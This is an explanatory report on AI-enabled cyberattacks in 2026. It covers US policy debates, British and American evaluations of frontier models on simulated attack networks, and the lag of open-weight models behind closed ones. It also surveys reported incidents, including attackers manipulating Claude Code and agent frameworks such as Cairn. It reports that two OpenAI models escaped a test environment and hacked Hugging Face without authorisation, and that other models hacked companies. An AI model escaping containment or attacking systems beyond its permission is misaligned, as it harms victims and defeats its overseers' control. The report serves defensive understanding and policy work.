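# AI-enabled cyberattacks: national security, political blame and the Pentagon's interest in frontier models

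## What did the White House fear in May 2026?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computers or networks in which artificial intelligence does a significant part of the work, either by helping human attackers or by acting largely on its own. The threat became an urgent political issue in Washington in April 2026, when the San Francisco company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and it was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic declined to release it to the public.

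On Monday 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was discussing government oversight of AI models before their release. According to AFP's summary of the story, carried in Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), officials wanted to avoid political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. They were also evaluating whether advanced models could provide useful capabilities to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* adds, from the same story, that some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models without any power to block their release.

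This was a reversal. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to share the results of their safety tests. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic, whose model now worried it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and about two months before the Times story the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it.

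### How good the sourcing is

The Times relied on unnamed sources, whom AFP describes as US officials and people with knowledge of the deliberations. They probably include people in the industry, since senior officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Shah, 2026, *White house considers vetting AI Models before they are released, NYT reports*). A White House official called talk of an executive order "speculation" and said that Trump would announce any policy himself.

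That fell short of a denial, and two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed on the record that the White House was studying an order. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him describing a process in which developers would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* meanwhile cites two sources of its own on a parallel plan, under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of the models that federal, state and local governments use. One of the two said the plan was older than Mythos.

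There is also decent evidence of military interest. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed White House official said in April that any technology the federal government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the ban on Anthropic. On 14 May, Paul Lyons, the Pentagon's principal deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" in MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*, and talked of also treating the problem as an opportunity. None of this shows whether the Pentagon wanted the models mainly for attack or for defence.

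The claim that the White House feared political fallout has the weakest support. No official made it on the record in the accounts of AFP, Reuters or Axios, and it concerns a motive that officials have good reason not to admit. The nearest thing to corroboration is a Wall Street Journal story of 7 May about a call in April between Vice President JD Vance and the heads of the big AI companies. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, relays that Vance was "alarmed" and warned of attacks that local governments were unprepared to defend against. This suggests he feared the attacks themselves. He may also have worried about voters, but an account of one phone call can't establish that. What officials did afterwards is better evidence of their motives than what unnamed colleagues said about them.

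The Times attributed the idea of first access without a veto only to "some officials". Hassett's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration suggests a veto, because the agency can keep a drug off the market. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) describes a plan modelled on Britain's approach, with officials checking that new releases meet safety standards. These accounts are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the proposals changed often, as Axios' sources said. According to those sources, economic and technology advisers worried about delays to deployment, while the national security side worried about a major attack. In June the White House settled on voluntary tests.

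No one in government defined "devastating" either. In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* (2026) had put the question to seven former senior officials and security experts. It describes an attack powerful enough to shut down hospitals, black out cities and disrupt core government systems, and several of the experts pointed to the weakness of utilities. Vance was worried about attacks on local banks, hospitals and waterworks, according to 오's *앤스로픽 '미소스'에 백악관 AI 전략 흔들...규제 vs 혁신 갈림길*, a Korean account of the Journal story. These are critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, and in the United States private owners run most of it. By either standard, a devastating attack stops something people need, so a large theft of records would not count.

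### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. For example, suppose a patient logs in to her dental practice's website and finds her record at an address ending in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's record, because the programmer had the site check that visitors are logged in but forgot to have it check whose record they are opening. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet.

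A thief registers as a patient and writes a short program that tries every number in turn and saves the pages it finds. The program is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. One of the saved pages belongs to the practice manager and includes a form for setting a new password. The thief sets one, logs in as the manager and can reach the billing system and the machines behind it, which makes this an intrusion. The remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Here it might be a single line of code that checks whether the visitor owns the record.

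Attacks on governments can work the same way on a larger scale. Hackers who broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, used a software vulnerability to reach its control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the rest of the platform, according to Ma (2026) in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*. Nobody has established that the hackers used AI.

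The thief and an honest security tester do the same work up to the moment of discovery. Both look for the missing check and prove they have found it by opening record 1042. A model that does this well is useful to both, and its skill alone doesn't reveal a user's intent. Officials ran into this problem almost immediately. Gokmen relays that they asked Anthropic to pause a wider release of Mythos to operators of critical digital infrastructure, though these operators could have used it to find their own flaws. Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that by June officials had considered letting the federal government's civilian cyber agency use the model to scan other agencies' networks.

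Once a flaw is discovered, a thief needs only one dental practice that has not installed the patch, while the defender has to write the patch, test it and get every practice to install it. For this reason, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to harden its defences within months. Rushing is risky, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026 officials said a likely reason for a grounding of flights was patches to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network that were meant to fix problems AI had found, according to Republic World's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*.

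Attackers also need more than knowledge of a flaw. Nick Polk, who heads the federal cybersecurity branch at the White House budget office, pointed out at the same May event as Lyons that an attacker must first get into the network, so strong identity checks still matter. The thief at the dental practice, for example, needed a patient's login to use the flaw.

### Who or what carries out the attack

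In the most familiar case, a person runs the attack and AI helps with parts of it. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July 2026 researchers had determined that attackers used AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. People disagree about how much this help adds. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data security company Rubrik, which sells protection against attacks, said in May that models like Mythos would give anyone with internet access the tools of a nation state, with no training. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a more modest claim in November. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said the attacks used old weaknesses and the tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary criminals lacked. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the centre's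 view is that attacks have become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

A person can also hand most of the work to an AI agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. Anthropic disclosed a campaign that worked this way in November 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers in the later stages had Anthropic's model Claude query the victims' databases, extract data, create hidden accounts for later access and sort the findings by intelligence value. The attackers reviewed the results and approved what to take. The British centre has since described "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a model to conventional hacking tools so that the model can plan a step, examine the result and adjust its next attempt.

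AI agents have also attacked without anyone's authorisation. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) also reports. Anthropic then found that some of its own models had hacked into three companies. Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, concluded that agents may increasingly replace people in carrying out large attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are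 Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell these cases apart. In *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Martin (2026) noted that the prime minister confirmed the November attack on Britain's benefits department was AI-enabled but did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had done the work itself. The difference affects blame, because a government has to answer for its defences when foreign hackers misuse a model, but if an American company's test goes wrong, people ask why nobody was supervising the company. The fears that reached the press in May were about hostile people with powerful tools, but the trouble two months later came from one of the companies the White House had been briefing. The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* reported that Democrats and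 some of Trump's supporters blamed his closeness to the industry.

### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. US Cyber Command conducts military operations in cyberspace and defends the Pentagon's systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps federal agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure protect themselves and warns them of security flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, evaluates AI models. The day after the Times story, the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

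Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and advises ministers. It told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and he read from the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on cyber defence and helps them respond to attacks.

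As Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) explained in April, CISA would normally have led efforts to help infrastructure operators benefit from a model like Mythos, but the administration had slashed its funding. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) found that CISA had a secondary role by late May. The White House had given the lead to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The agency that normally warns hospitals and water utilities was therefore short of staff at a time when Vance was worried about them.

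### Chronology, November 2025 to December 2026

AI's role is documented in the November 2025 campaign and the July break-in. The British government asserts that AI also played a role in the attack on its benefits department. No one has established that it did in the October hacking spree as a whole or in the American breaches of November.

- November 2025: Anthropic discloses that attackers directed its model Claude in a hacking campaign.
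- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to a hand-picked group of companies.
- 4 May 2026: The New York Times reports that the White House is considering a review of new models.
- June 2026: The administration says it will ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking skills for voluntary tests.
- 9–13 July 2026: Two OpenAI models attack Hugging Face without authorisation.
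- October 2026: In "Black October", hackers hit hundreds of companies and institutions, and North Korean hackers take $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.
- 18 November 2026: The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) denies that a malign actor caused a run of technology outages.
- 19 November 2026: News breaks of Cairncross's departure, covered by Sexton (2026), in *White House Cybersecurity Official Is Out*.
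- 24–27 November 2026: The press reports breaches of unclassified CIA data, in Business Today's *CIA and ODNI hit by cyber breach, unclassified data affected* among others, and of the Air Force's Cloud One.
- 26 November 2026: An attack hits Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and four days later Burnham calls it AI-enabled.

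## What can frontier models do in cyber attack and defence?

On test systems, frontier models can now carry out all four steps the thief took at the dental practice: finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, combining it with a second weakness, and moving from the website to the machines behind it. The best models can complete the whole sequence on these systems without human help.

A model finds flaws by reading a program's code and looking for assumptions the programmer didn't check, such as that whoever opens record 1042 owns it. It can then run the program and try to break the assumption, which weeds out false alarms. Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

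The thief needed a few lines of code to turn a flaw into an exploit, but this is much harder against a modern web browser, which has several layers of protection. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures only this step by giving the model the flaw. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model first has to reach the flawed code and crash the program. It then has to read and change memory that should be off limits, take control of what the program does next, and finally make it run code of the attacker's choosing, which lets the attacker hijack the target. The most capable models reached that last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

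A single flaw often gives an attacker very little. One flaw might expose a file containing a login for another machine, and a second flaw might give control of that machine. A security team that grades each flaw separately could call them all minor. To combine them in an attack, a model has to keep track of its findings and identify which ones make others useful. Moving through a network is the same task on a larger scale, with many machines and many dead ends, and it takes human experts between hours and weeks.

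### The Last Ones

Britain's AISI measures how well models carry out the whole attack sequence on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

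Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

Completion rates can jump like this after quite small improvements, so a model can go from hardly ever completing an attack to completing most of them within a few months. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each. It would finish about 27% of the time with a 96% chance of success at every step, and about 52% of the time with a 98% chance. The real range is more complicated, because models can try again after a failure and the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge,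 as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

A second range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to the attacks that worried Vance. It centres on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

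Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no defensive tools and nobody watching for intruders, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The Last Ones also contains a route planted for the attacker to find. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. That is still worrying, since many clinics and water utilities have such systems.

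### How fast the models are improving

Ranges take months to build and AISI had only two in May, so it uses a larger set of short tasks to measure the pace of progress. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert needs, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

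AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow a little under threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

The estimate is reasonably robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, imply 4.2 months. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and few experts have been timed on them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can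 do. On the ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, so the tasks are too easy to show its limit. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends and do not represent a jump. It cites researchers who correctly predicted in early 2025 how well models would do a year later on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. This is weak evidence about hacking, because it concerns a different skill and the forecast came due before Mythos Preview appeared. The Forum is right that a capable hacking model in 2026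 should not have astonished anyone who followed the trend. But AISI did follow the trend, and the models still surprised it later in the year.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted attack route. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines monitors for malicious activity. The models began without a login. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research part and gave them no other guidance.

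Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December the institute announced that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

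The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This suggests that the models could cope with a network whose weaknesses nobody has written about, although one simulated company is a small sample.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger defences, which did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued since September. Zero Energy has no cloud services, which most real companies rely on.

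The models also had an advantage that AISI hadn't intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach internal services from the start, access that a real attacker would first have to gain. They still had no login, but Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, rightly stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it. Specialists had spent months securing this network, and the NCSC had helped to review its architecture, but they still missed the mistake. Ordinary companies with older equipment and fewer experts presumably have more such mistakes in their networks.

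Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly cautioned in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

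OpenAI rates its models against thresholds of danger in its Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the higher of two thresholds, for cyber capability. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when that model launched in November. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

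Zero Energy comes close to testing that second condition, and AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models. This confirmation is useful because a company that grades its own products has reasons to exaggerate their power as well as to play down their risks. It is not conclusive, because no one at the simulated company was trying to remove the intruder.

### Project Glasswing

OpenAI released its Critical models to the public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic had been more cautious in April with Mythos Preview, which it offered only through Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for large technology, security and financial companies. The Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic wanted the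 participants to find and fix flaws in the world's most important software before similar models became widely available.

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-documented case. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports second-hand that Mythos Preview helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in it. An earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, including 14 of high severity. No one disclosed how severe the 271 were, so we can't tell how many of them an attacker could have used. Some may only have crashed the browser.

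The increase from 22 to 271 can be read as good or bad news. Firefox is rid of hundreds of flaws, but the first search missed most of them, and the next model may find more. The two searches may also have differed in effort, in which case part of the increase is not due to the model.

Defenders outside the software industry have started to use frontier models too. The British government has tried them in its own cyber defence through a joint centre of the NCSC and the science department, described in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains how the institute's engineers had models search its own cloud platform for misconfigurations, which are wrong settings, like the one in Zero Energy's router, rather than errors in the software. Each organisation has to find and correct its own misconfigurations, whereas Mozilla can correct a flaw in Firefox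 for all its users.

### Does attack or defence gain more?

The argument that AI favours attackers starts from the asymmetry at the dental practices, where a thief needs only one unpatched site. AI makes this worse by making it quicker and easier to find a flaw from its patch. Anyone can compare the patched software with the old version to see what was wrong, but this used to take skill and time, which gave users a chance to install the update. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly because it could build exploits for known flaws that people had not yet patched. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Many can't, and those that hurry may break their own systems, as officials suspect happened at the Federal Aviation Administration.

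Defenders have advantages of their own. A software maker has the complete source code, which outsiders often lack, and can search it for flaws before the product goes on sale. It doesn't have to hide or get past a login. When it fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is permanently protected from it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Real attackers must also get round the safeguards on public models, find an initial way in and avoid detection. AISI thinks these barriers still matter.

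How much defenders gain from frontier models depends heavily on how many flaws there are to find. If a program contains a few hundred serious ones, a determined developer can use each new model to find and fix most of them, and attackers who get the same model a year later will find little. If the number is practically unlimited, the defender's search hardly reduces the attacker's chances, because the two will usually find different flaws. The Firefox numbers are consistent with both possibilities. If Mozilla repeats the search with a stronger model and finds fewer flaws, that would be good evidence that the supply is limited enough for defenders to benefit.

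The other constraint is people. In October 2025 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the most underrated threat was that AI would reveal how vulnerable everyone is and leave them without the capacity to respond. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* quotes him expecting a "painful correction" for organisations that can't defend themselves with AI, though he thought the country would end up far better off. On this view, the bottleneck soon shifts from finding flaws to the people who must decide which of 271 reports matter, write the patches and check that nothing else breaks.

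According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, planned to say in a speech on 3 November that AI had made it possible to exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, rather than creating new ways to attack. That is mostly reassuring, because the remedies for old weaknesses are familiar. Zero Energy makes it a little less so. A week after the speech, AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a network that followed many of the best practices, and the model got in by working out techniques for itself.

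Whitehouse's division between organisations that can use AI and those that can't seems the most convincing answer. Mozilla, Google and the big banks will probably be better off, because they have engineers, source code and early access to models. A small waterworks has old equipment, no security team and no say in when its suppliers issue patches, so it will probably be worse off for some years. An attack on it could do the kind of damage that Washington fears. A country's software could therefore get safer on average while the risk of a devastating attack rises.

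### The open-weight lag

Project Glasswing can help only while attackers lack a comparable model. Rival companies caught up quickly, and by the summer four publicly released models had completed The Last Ones. Their developers could at least monitor users and block them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files and run them outside the developer's supervision. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

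The leading open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from AISI's short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which used its own evaluations, also found the two models about equal on cyber skills. The 7-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

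The open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro is worse at hacking than the others, but an attacker who doesn't mind failing can use it to try dozens of targets for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of the model's files. They called the results preliminary and updated them on 12 August. The table compares Kimi K3 with other models on The Last Ones.

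| Model | Weights | Date | Average steps, of 32 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | Closed | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

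By average steps, Kimi K3 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and so about five months behind, which fits AISI's estimate. By first completions, it was only three months behind Mythos Preview. It was much weaker at building exploits, taking none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to the final stage, while the best models averaged 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the American models' safeguards to make the comparison.

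The gap between the best open and closed models can be calculated from AISI's two numbers. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as the best open model's with a 4-month lag (2^(4/4.7)) and about 2.8 times as long with a 7-month lag (2^(7/4.7)). So if the best open model could reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, the best closed model could do tasks that take an expert between about 1 hour 48 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes.

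This calculation is only illustrative. The upper figure is less reliable than the lower one because it combines a doubling time from the short tasks with a 7-month lag from the ranges. The 4.7-month doubling time also dates from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those models started a faster trend, the same lag in months now means a bigger gap in ability, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump on schedule. The ratio also hides thresholds. A model that handles tasks half as long may pose much less than half the threat, since the difference on ExploitBench was between 20 working exploits and none.

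Defenders mainly want to know how long they have before open models match frontier models. The NCSC now puts that lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Astra appeared in September 2026, so on the agency's figures an open equivalent could arrive between January and March 2027. Patching the systems of every hospital and water company in that time would be difficult even for a government with a fully staffed cyber agency.

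## What attacks have used AI, and has any been devastating?

Attackers have used AI in hundreds of reported cyberattacks since 2023, but none has been devastating. By 17 November 2026, the public list *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had 289 entries, 177 of them from that year. In 197 of the 289 attacks, AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning an executive's voice for a fraud. In 67 it worked with some independence, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. The last two kinds are becoming more common, rising from 13 of the 80 entries for 2025 to 79 of the 177 for 2026.

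The list counts published reports, so it may have grown partly because more people look for AI in attacks and write about it. Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers. Most of the others depend on a single organisation, often a company that sells security products or AI models.

### Spies, criminals and a zero-day

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is probably still the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to get into targets including financial institutions and government agencies (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). Anthropic counted about thirty targets and estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

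That percentage is easy to misread because a program can do nearly all the work while people make the important decisions. The thief at the dental practice could say that his program did 99 percent of it, since the program opened thousands of records while he only picked the practice and decided what to steal. The attackers in the Claude campaign also kept important decisions for themselves, including what to take. Anthropic could see what they asked Claude to do, so it had good evidence of AI's role. It could see less of the victims' networks, and outsiders can't easily check its claim about the Chinese state. The known damage from the campaign is stolen data.

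In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale against a popular system administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker, and the criminals may never have used the exploit. WTOP News' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) reports that Google stopped the operation before it did any damage and saw no evidence that a hostile government was behind it.

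Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence is stronger for the writing, because the code was full of tutorial-style comments and included an invented severity score, which a criminal has no reason to add. The code doesn't show how the criminals found the flaw. Google points out that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, similar to the one at the dental practice, and that models are better than older automated scanners at spotting such flaws. AI may well have found it, but a person could have too.

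The July intrusion into Taiwanese government systems did more harm. ExecutiveBiz reports that Dream, an Israeli security company, found that suspected Chinese operatives had used publicly available AI agents, each with its own target and method, in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July. They compromised 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attack also affected a nuclear safety agency, suppliers of government IT and at least seven energy companies. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", but that is not a measurement, and the evidence comes mainly from this one company. The effect on energy companies is the most worrying part, although ExecutiveBiz mentions no power cuts.

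Google's report of 16 November covers an intrusion in the American aerospace industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* links the activity to Cairn, free software that gives an AI model a goal to work towards step by step. This case is the hardest to assess because Coin Insider says only that the activity targeted aerospace organisations, without naming a victim or attacker or giving a figure for the damage.

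A more important finding in the same Google report is a fully autonomous attack pipeline that turned newly released patches into working exploits and launched them without human input. In September the company had still seen no such pipelines in use, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), but by November it had discovered this one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) adds that the operator left comments in Russian, seemed interested in French media and education websites, and had stored data from victims on the same server. The automation covered finding and exploiting flaws, and Google did not claim that AI ran the whole operation.

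### Free tools and cheap models

Cairn is one of the "agentic offensive frameworks" that Britain's NCSC has warned about. Security testers use such tools to attack networks with the owner's permission, but anyone can download them.

In the best-documented campaign, attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and broke into or took data from 10 of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports these findings from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Many of the targets were suppliers to chipmakers, defence bodies or human rights groups, and Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that the aim was to collect intelligence for China. At an American teachers' union, Cairn, the AI framework the attackers used, logged access to more than a million members'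 records.

The attackers often gave the model little more than the victim's web address and a one-line goal, though somebody had collected shared passwords for one target beforehand. Unit 42 thinks that one person or a small team attacked all 19 organisations within two weeks. The campaign suggests that attackers no longer need more skilled people to attack more targets at once.

Amazon investigated a campaign against universities in East Asia that began on 8 September. An operator linked to China gave Cairn a list of addresses and a goal, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). The agents failed for most of a day, then found a zero-day in medical imaging software and used it to get in. A person later directed them towards a second university. Gambit Security found that a criminal operator had also used Cairn,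 combining it with two similar tools to breach at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000 payment card records.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, another free tool, since at least August. The warning, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), said ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The FBI linked it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed about 67,000 people's details, and to a breach of a cloud backup service that exposed more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) relays a report that ARTEX also played a part in the November breach of unclassified CIA data. Investigators have not publicly confirmed this.

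Other governments reported cases in the same weeks:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- India's national cyber response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports.
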